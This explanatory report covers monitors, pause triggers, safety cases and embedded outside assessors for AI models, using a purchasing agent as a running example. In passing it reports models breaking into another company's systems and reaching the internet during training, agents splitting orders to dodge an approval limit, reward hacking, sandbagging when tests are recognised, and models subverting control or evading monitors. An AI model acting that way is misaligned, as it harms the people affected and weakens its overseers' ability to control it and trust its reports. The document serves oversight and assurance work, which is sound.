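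Letting users handle the alarms can also reduce the burden. For its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The user knows what the task was and can often resolve an alarm in seconds. But the user also wants the work finished, so in the purchasing company, the employee waiting for toner could explain a flagged order but shouldn't be able to release it.

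### Triggers that fire too late

A trigger that depends on evidence of a violation can't prevent the first violation, which may be the one that matters most when the agent is fast. At Hugging Face, the agent was already inside another company's systems when someone there noticed it. On September 20, the alert came after the model had reached the internet.

According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Prevention would be better than pausing if the guardrails were reliable, but Anthropic had itself found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. A company with fast or powerful agents needs both prevention and intervention triggers, because they fail in different ways.

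When harm happens quickly, the remedy is to intervene before a human decides. OpenAI's automatic stop does this for internet access during training, and the hold does it for purchases. This causes more unnecessary interruptions, which is tolerable when they are short and easy to reverse.

Slower dangers leave more time to respond, but delay can still do harm. Nearly four months passed between the July 15 models and Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold. If progress was twice as fast as before, those months brought roughly as much progress as eight months would have at the old pace. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, so the delay probably did little harm this time. An early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while the risk is still low, so it has to be far enough below the dangerous level to allow for the progress made while people gather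 evidence, argue about it and act. That margin has to grow as progress speeds up.

The purchasing company can measure its own margin in the same way. If a vendor ships within an hour and won't take returns, the weekly audit can protect only later purchases, so the approval check has to run before the company sends the order.

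## Safety cases: joining evidence into an argument

The purchasing company now has 300 clean test runs, a repaired approval check, a log that the security team controls and a rule for holding doubtful orders. The finance director wants to know whether the agent should keep buying supplies next year, and none of these is enough on its own to answer that.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer starts with one claim about one system in one setting, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The writer also states the assumptions and the doubts that would defeat the argument if correct. A test report leaves the reader to work out most of this. A result of "300 runs, no violations" could come from a safe agent, a judge that misses most violations, or a test that included only six large orders.

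### A small case for the purchasing agent

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a year and, as before, one in fifty exceeds $10,000. The company wants to claim that version 4 of the agent, buying office supplies from approved vendors, will cause expected losses of less than $50,000 next year through purchases that lacked a manager's approval. That claim needs five premises:

| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it | Do run audits support it? |
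|---|---|---|---|
| All the agent's purchases go through the ordering system | Limited access rights; vendor invoices matched to orders | An invoice with no matching order | No |
| Fewer than 1% of requests above the limit end in an unapproved purchase | 300 such requests, run on a copy of the ordering system and read by people, with no violation | Split orders in real use, or signs that the agent recognised the test | Yes |
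| About 200 requests will exceed the limit | Last year's requests | A new office, or a rise in prices | Partly |
| An unapproved purchase costs $20,000 on average | Returns, disputes and staff time in past cases | One far larger loss | No |
| The agent, the check and the rules stay as tested | The release gate and the log of changes | A model update that the supplier didn't announce | Partly |

One per cent of 200 large requests is two unapproved purchases, which would cost $40,000 at $20,000 each. The claim would still hold if large requests rose to 240 or the average loss rose to $24,000, but not if both happened. These figures are averages, so even if the violation rate were exactly 1%, the company would have about a one-in-three chance of three or more unapproved purchases in the year.

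Audits of the runs contribute most to the estimate of the violation rate. If the company had used an automated judge that catches one violation in five, instead of people, to read the 300 records, the upper bound on the rate would be 5% and the possible loss would be $200,000. The company also has to argue that its copy of the ordering system was realistic.

Audits cannot show that all purchases go through the ordering system, because a purchase made another way may leave no run record. That evidence has to come from access rights and invoices. The accounts department has to estimate the average loss, and it may have only a handful of past cases. The other two premises are forecasts. Run records show how many large requests came in last year and which version of the agent handled them, but not whether the company will open an office in March.

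No audit can show that a $50,000 loss is acceptable, so the figure isn't a premise of the safety case. Someone with authority over the budget has to accept the loss and sign for it.

Doubts about the premises also add up. If the company were 95% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only 77% sure that all five were true.

### From nuclear plants to language models

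Safety cases are much older than language models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations from 1992 require them for offshore installations, and the method has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. It suits regulators who set a goal and let each operator argue how its plant meets it, instead of prescribing the same measures for everyone.

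Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and references to data or results at the bottom. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

The argument rests on a risk assessment. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and document what remains. A named risk owner then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection. British regulation requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop only when further protection would cost grossly more than it is worth. By that standard, being below $50,000 isn't enough to make the purchasing company's $40,000 loss acceptable. If the company could halve that loss by spending a day programming the request form to store the quantity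 as a number, it should do that too.

In 2024, researchers began to recommend safety cases for the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

That November, the UK AI Security Institute published a template for models with offensive cyber capabilities. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024) wanted to combine existing safety techniques in one explicit argument about acceptable risk. They chose to argue from inability, on the grounds that a model poses little risk of a certain harm if it lacks the skill to cause it.

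### Why inability arguments expire

Inability was a natural starting point for safety cases. A developer who can show that a model cannot find security flaws doesn't have to know what the model would do with them or who its users are. The evidence is a set of tests the model has failed, and it becomes weaker as models improve, well before they pass those tests.

If a model completes a certain attack once in a hundred attempts on average, evaluators who make ten attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools or instructions may also raise the success rate after the test, and a model that detects the test may perform below its ability.

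An inability case argues that a model can't cause serious harm, and eventually that premise becomes false. Nobody could honestly write one for Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue either that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its capabilities. Both arguments are harder to support with evidence. The first has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and the second has to cover how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

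A company that deploys an agent can argue that the agent is unable to cause harm because it lacks the access, rather than the skill. The purchasing agent's account can't place a single order above $10,000 without approval, and a more capable model wouldn't gain extra ordering rights. This kind of argument holds up longer as models improve, but it has to be made carefully. The agent in the toner run had this restriction and still bought $12,400 worth of toner. A model with strong hacking skills might bypass the account's limits altogether.

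### What frontier AI left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation. That record is relevant only if AI safety cases also use the techniques behind it, and Feakins and colleagues find that many of those techniques were not adopted.

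Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the published work on frontier AI starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests found nothing bad. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one step in that process.

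A second problem is missing argument. The 2024 template bases a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it wrote "300 clean runs" next to the violation rate without saying who read the runs or where the requests came from.

Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of this work defines harm. One influential framework counts only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Engineers have long treated a badly specified goal as a hazard, but it is unclear when one would count as harm under this definition. Other researchers imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more likely, because a developer that doesn't understand its system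 depends more on careful habits.

The result could be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues see the same worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They think the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their example covers two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they cite measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards.

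The criticism is mostly fair, but AI developers have a reason to test finished models so heavily. Aerospace engineers can often calculate how a design change affects the chance of failure, whereas nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects the chance that a model deceives its users. Developers have to train the model and then test it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods probably won't transfer, and their example is an illustration based on published research, not a case for a real system. Still, a developer can easily record which hazards it considered before training and why it chose one method over another. A company that rents its model can record this only for its own choices, such as the agent's access rights, and has to ask the supplier about the rest.

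### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 partly address this complaint by calling for safety documentation during training as well as before release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, describes what the documentation should contain.

The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should review training data with software and by hand, and use agents to find and repair faulty tasks that reward a model for cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. They should protect the model's working environment and the infrastructure it runs on with several layers of security, keep trying to breach those layers, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in evaluations and in internal use. Monitoring should reliably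 catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The last rule would not have stopped the September 20 run, because someone did acknowledge the alert. The pause should depend on whether anyone has made a decision. Reliable monitoring for known kinds of misbehaviour also gives no evidence about unknown kinds, so a safety case would need a separate argument for those.

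After the training team writes its case, someone else writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The team must reply before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. In their performance reviews, the leaders responsible for the run answer for the case and any incident. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect at once.

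An ordinary company could copy the dissent report almost unchanged. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so the report partly addresses Greenblatt's worry. In the purchasing company, a colleague given an afternoon to find flaws in the safety case might ask whether managers read the orders they approve. The vetoes are harder to assess from outside because everyone who holds one works for OpenAI.

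The third part covers investigations of serious misalignment. Researchers should look for the cause by experiment, for example by removing one element of the training and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Staff can ask for the raw records and for samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions once the investigation ends. According to 凤凰网, developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as data it generated or answers it graded for other models. The purchasing company has the same problem on a smaller scale, since replacing a faulty version of its agent would not correct a list of preferred vendors which that version had drawn up.

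OpenAI acknowledges that this is less rigorous than the practice in aviation or nuclear power, which it says is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". For now, a training run can go ahead on documentation that falls short of a full safety case.

### Pacing development by safety cases

Some people in the AI industry want safety cases to do more than inform such decisions. They propose that, before deploying a model, a company should have to convince outside assessors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it failed to convince them, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that this requirement would take effect too late and would probably allow dangerous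 work.

Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Westover also argues that even if we could identify every deployment that would do direct harm, blocking only those would be a mistake, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, from a company that never deployed it. Rivals are also more likely to believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later. A sudden stop may not give governments time to reach an agreement. The rule would also discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, since both can produce evidence against them, and the public would then know less about what the models can do.

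The other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects the companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Assessors might also favour some companies over others. A lesser worry is that the process could pause development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

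The timing objection applies mainly to a narrow version of the proposal. A safety case doesn't have to wait for deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines call for documentation before training continues. It can also address theft by including the premise that nobody will steal the model during the training run, though the security failures Westover cites would make that premise hard to support. But requiring safety cases earlier doesn't make a company's promise to stop any more believable.

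If nobody can make a compelling case, the rule as written stops the model, so the model would get a stamp of approval only if assessors accepted a weak argument. That may well happen under pressure, but lawmakers would face much the same pressure over the measures Westover prefers, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research and a cap on the computing power that companies use for that research.

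One clear advantage of those measures is that an inspector can check a model's age without judging an argument. Westover argues convincingly against using safety cases as the only brake, but agrees that risk assessment should help to set the pace. A sensible combination would be a fixed limit that applies whatever the safety case concludes, and that the safety case can tighten but never loosen. The purchasing company would be doing this if it kept the $10,000 rule however good the agent's safety case looked.

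### Whether the science is ready

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. Long, a doctoral student in the same York research community as Feakins and colleagues, is less confident than they are that the community's methods work for advanced AI.

Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, with the things the designer controls inside it and the environment outside. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the designer's risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody on the project can control. The engineers then state the conditions in which the system has to be safe, usually considering its intended use but not attacks on it. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system soon meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study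 of what an agent is and how it reasons and pursues goals.

Even for the purchasing agent, the boundary is a little hard to draw. An employee who needs eighty cartridges and files two requests for forty is outside a boundary drawn around the agent, but inside one drawn around the purchasing process. The company can choose either, as long as the safety case states which. A more capable system may act outside whichever boundary the company chooses. OpenAI's engineers are unlikely to have counted Hugging Face's computers as part of the system they were testing, but the models broke into them. A list of operating conditions is also less useful when the system can seek out conditions that aren't on it.

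One can answer Long by treating an unfinished safety case as a way to find out which science is missing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The argument doesn't depend on the model being weak. It rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game implies that the system is mostly honest.
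- The system won't become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The sketch also lists open research problems whose solution could make the argument compelling. One is the link between good debating and honesty, and the sketch shows what depends on it. Engineers can therefore start before the science is finished. This justifies writing safety cases for highly capable models but not yet relying on them, so Long's argument is stronger given the current science.

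The objection is much weaker for an agent that buys office supplies. The company's case rests on access rights, some arithmetic and a manager's approval, so the company doesn't need a theory of what the agent wants. But the case assumes that the agent can't bypass the ordering system, and the strongest models of 2026 have the skills to attempt a bypass.

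## Outside assessors: access, independence and authority

Everyone who has worked on the purchasing agent's safety case so far is a company employee, including the colleague who looked for flaws in it and the finance director who will accept or reject it. The board, an insurer or a large customer might want an outside opinion, so suppose the company hires an accounting firm to check the agent.

The weight the firm's report deserves depends on what the accountants may see, whether they rely on the company for money or goodwill, what they may publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings. An assessor can be strong in one of these respects and weak in the others, though people often use the word "independent" to cover them all. For example, the accountants might have no ties to the company but see only the runs that the purchasing department picked. Or they might see everything but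 have to let the head of purchasing edit the report.

Who chooses the evidence matters at least as much as the amount. Suppose four of the agent's 200 large requests a year end in an unapproved purchase, which is twice the rate the safety case allows. If the accountants pick 60 of the 200 large requests at random, they have about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the four. If they pick 60 at random from all 10,000 requests, the chance is about 2%. If the purchasing department picks the 60, the chance may be zero.

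### Why assessors moved inside AI companies

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A misaligned model can do serious harm while only the developer's own staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the problem, because it happened well before there was a final version to test.

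METR's work for Anthropic shows how access has grown. For a review in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) used further non-public material and found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

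METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. It published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the original. This is a good habit for any assessor, because if an assessor publishes only a final report, written after the organisation has fixed the problems, nobody else learns what was wrong.

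Anthropic held a veto over these earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could block or redact their work but did neither. They made small changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes the published reviews harder to interpret as a set, because readers can't know whether the company blocked others.

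### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic gave up the veto in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Its criteria for assessors include expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company.

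Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools. They can publish without the company's consent (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Access does not ensure that assessors ask the right questions, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside it (cited in EconoTimes, 2026).

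Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Having several assessors helps only if they examine some of the same things, because otherwise none of them can notice another's mistakes.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower and differ from one another.

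Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They allow Apollo to publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way.

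Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. The engineer might be mistaken, so it makes sense to require confirmation, but OpenAI, the company being assessed, decides whether to give it. If OpenAI declines to attest to the claim, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which makes refusing somewhat embarrassing. Apollo would still be in a much stronger position if it could check the monitor's log itself.

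Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot starting in December. It will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail:

- Its staff get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning.
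- They can read selected tests, many transcripts of earlier runs and safety-case documents.
- They can request more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.
- OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but not for the work, and it must approve each member of the team.
- Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

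Transluce controls what its report says, subject to redactions, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. The public will therefore see its results only for released models, even though Apollo's main reason for moving assessors inside was the risk from models before release. The committee will receive the complete report.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, one of a large training run and one of the company's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders have less reason to treat them as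 independent assurance.

| Arrangement | What the assessor may see | Ties to the developer | What it may publish | Published duty to act on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic | Risk reports and, in some reviews, internal documents and interviews | No payment, but free use of models | Whatever Anthropic didn't veto or redact | None |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with "employee-like" access | The same, plus office space and equipment | Its conclusions, with no veto but some redactions | None |
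| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitors and approved staff | Earlier joint research | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what staff say | None |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, run records and monitoring records from one training run | No payment, but free use of models | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff | Results for released models, with redactions | None, but a board committee gets the full report |
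| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons from the work | None |

Every arrangement is weakest in the last column, the power to act on findings. Access and publication rights have improved quickly since the summer, but the companies have kept that power.

Outside researchers have mostly criticised the assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment,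 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The rule about unapproved employees seems the most harmful of these limits, because an employee with something uncomfortable to report is unlikely to do so if the employer will know about it. The purchasing company can avoid the same mistake by giving its staff the accountants' phone number and telling the head of purchasing not to ask who called.

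### METR's two-part proposal

In October 2026, METR proposed a two-part assessment. Assessors first survey the misbehaviour a company has already recorded, then test whether that record understates the risk.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far aims both to survey known misbehaviour and to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR gets records of training and testing runs and of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for the survey. To find missed failures, it can also use versions of the model saved during training. It can search the records in its own way and run experiments that try to provoke bad behaviour. METR chooses its priorities within overall limits that OpenAI sets.

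The accountants could do the same with the purchasing agent. Suppose the automated judge has found 12 split orders that reviewers have confirmed. The accountants copy 50 ordinary runs, insert a split order into each copy and find that the judge catches only ten of the 50. If the inserted splits are about as hard to spot as real ones, the true number of split orders is nearer 60 than 12.

An assessor who did only the survey would reward companies with poor monitoring, because they record little misbehaviour. An assessor who ran only experiments might provoke behaviour that never occurs in practice. An assessment therefore needs both. Even with both, the OpenAI assessment covers a single training run, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the next run.

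OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors, following an earlier exercise in which METR looked for their weaknesses. A monitor that looks reliable on ordinary runs may fail against a model that tries to evade it, so the test should provide evidence that neither part of the survey of the training run would.

### When Anthropic redacted the evidence

METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed what assessors can learn with good access and how little of it they may be able to pass on. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before the October announcement. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not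 ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

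This left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself put it. Some of the evidence was published. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's own range was similarly wide, so readers probably have to trust it for its choice of two as the most likely figure and its estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

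Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their work. This concern is valid for safety as well as commercial reasons, since a report that helped every developer speed up would make the risk worse.

The usual compromise of redacting the secrets and publishing the findings works badly for Anthropic, because the secrets are the evidence for the findings. A competitor would like to read the evidence of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, and why. The purchasing company doesn't have this difficulty, since its accountants can leave out vendors' prices and still report how many orders the agent split.

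The problem of redaction has partial remedies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR was able to state that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers a lot when it is true, and its absence is a useful warning. When the redactions matter, a second assessor could read the full evidence and say whether the conclusions follow. The company could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year or two, when most of them would be of little use to a rival.

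### Checking claims or looking for evidence

Apollo has organised its work at OpenAI around four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Assessing claims like these is useful because everyone knows beforehand what the assessor is trying to establish. Each claim also implies what access the assessor needs. Nobody can judge the third without records of internal use, so if OpenAI withheld them, Apollo could point to the claim OpenAI had left unsupported. Apollo will report the questions it couldn't assess. It considers the right to explain such conditions and limits publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to the agreement.

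Some of these claims are easier to test than others. One clear example of subversion would refute the third claim. Failed attempts, however many, cannot fully establish the second, because someone who tried harder might succeed. The fourth claim is weaker than it sounds, since a model might act without writing down its reasons.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. AI companies don't make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to confirm or refute, and no company has published claims that cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence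 as possible.

Cotra sees three benefits in publication, all of which the November redactions weakened. Competing companies can learn from one another's safety methods, which are otherwise hard to share for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, can join the discussion. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

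Cotra is right about the present state of the science, but Apollo's approach is less rigid than the word "claim" suggests. An assessor testing whether models have attempted subversion still has to search the records with an open mind. The danger is that a company and its assessor will agree only on claims that are easy to support. A good list of claims should therefore come with a list of worries that nobody has turned into a claim yet. For the purchasing agent, the claim that "fewer than 1% of large requests end in an unapproved purchase" is precise enough that assessors can mostly just check it.

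### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison absurd and argued in September, before the agreement began, that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and without real power.

Gyges considers METR's closeness to AI companies the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify many people with such ties. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is what the companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme paid for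 by a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has no legal standing, so Anthropic can simply ask it to leave.

METR's account of its own rules addresses some concerns about its independence. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It also acknowledges that it gets free use of models. But disclosure only tells readers about a conflict, whereas an accounting firm would usually have to take the conflicted person off the job. METR needs to use the models to test them, so some free use is hard to avoid. It also uses them for its general research and engineering, and paying for the latter use would remove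 an obvious objection.

METR's published work is the better reply. METR wrote that the February risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and in November it criticised the August report as well. These criticisms don't rule out that friendship sometimes softens its wording, but they count against the stronger claim that METR is incapable of independent judgement.

Gyges has a stronger argument about size. METR's study of research acceleration took about eleven weeks and answered roughly one question. At that rate, one team could answer four or five such questions a year, in a company whose methods change within months. Six people can learn a great deal from a well-chosen sample of the company's work, but they can't watch it all.

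Lack of authority, which Gyges ranks last, is the hardest objection to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can impose penalties, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Publication does put some pressure on companies. Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that the reviews were the reason. A company that cared less about its reputation could ignore the same findings. Embedded assessors can give a regulator useful evidence, but they don't replace one.

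### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can justify. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper treats AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

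The scale distinguishes stronger outside reviews from weaker ones. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months and cover agreed subjects, so they belong near the bottom. METR's presence at Anthropic is harder to place. It looks more continuous, but even an assessor who stays for years is easy to deceive if they rely on documents that the company selects. The assessor also needs evidence that the company can't choose or alter, such as a log with an outside witness or records from a supplier.

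An ordinary company rarely needs the highest level on the scale. The accountants checking the purchasing agent can compare its orders with vendors' invoices, which the purchasing department doesn't write. That comparison alone would expose most attempts to hide a purchase.

### Assessors for ordinary deployers

Companies that use AI without developing it have less to hide from rivals, but they also have fewer assessors to choose from and know less about what to ask for. Kim and colleagues built a four-part process for these companies. A responsibility matrix shows who takes part at each stage of a system's life. An interview guide lists questions for each of those people, and the assessor uses a maturity matrix to compare their answers with good practice. The fourth part is a report template that borrows from accounting.

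They tried the framework on two systems, a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. They also interviewed experts about it. The early results suggest that the framework works in quite different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. Two cases can't show how many problems it misses, and interviews depend on what people know and are willing to say. For the purchasing agent, the accountants would want to combine the framework with their random sample of runs. Interviews might reveal that managers approve orders without reading them, which no run record would show, while the sample would reveal split orders that nobody at the company has noticed.

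Singapore tested the technical side on a larger scale. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants drew four main lessons:

- Test what matters in the particular setting, which general benchmarks often don't cover.
- Don't expect suitable test data to exist already.
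- Look at the steps inside an application as well as its final output.
- Use models as judges, but with skill and caution.

The pilot was voluntary, so the organisations that joined were probably more willing than most to let outsiders look.

The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance named four problems in the market. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of a service, because the field has few agreed standards. Assessors need a mix of technical, legal and ethical skills that few people have. Companies hesitate to share the information that assessors need. The tools and methods haven't kept up with the technology. The government proposed an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a code of ethics, a description of the skills required and guidance on access to information. It thought certification of assessors should come later.

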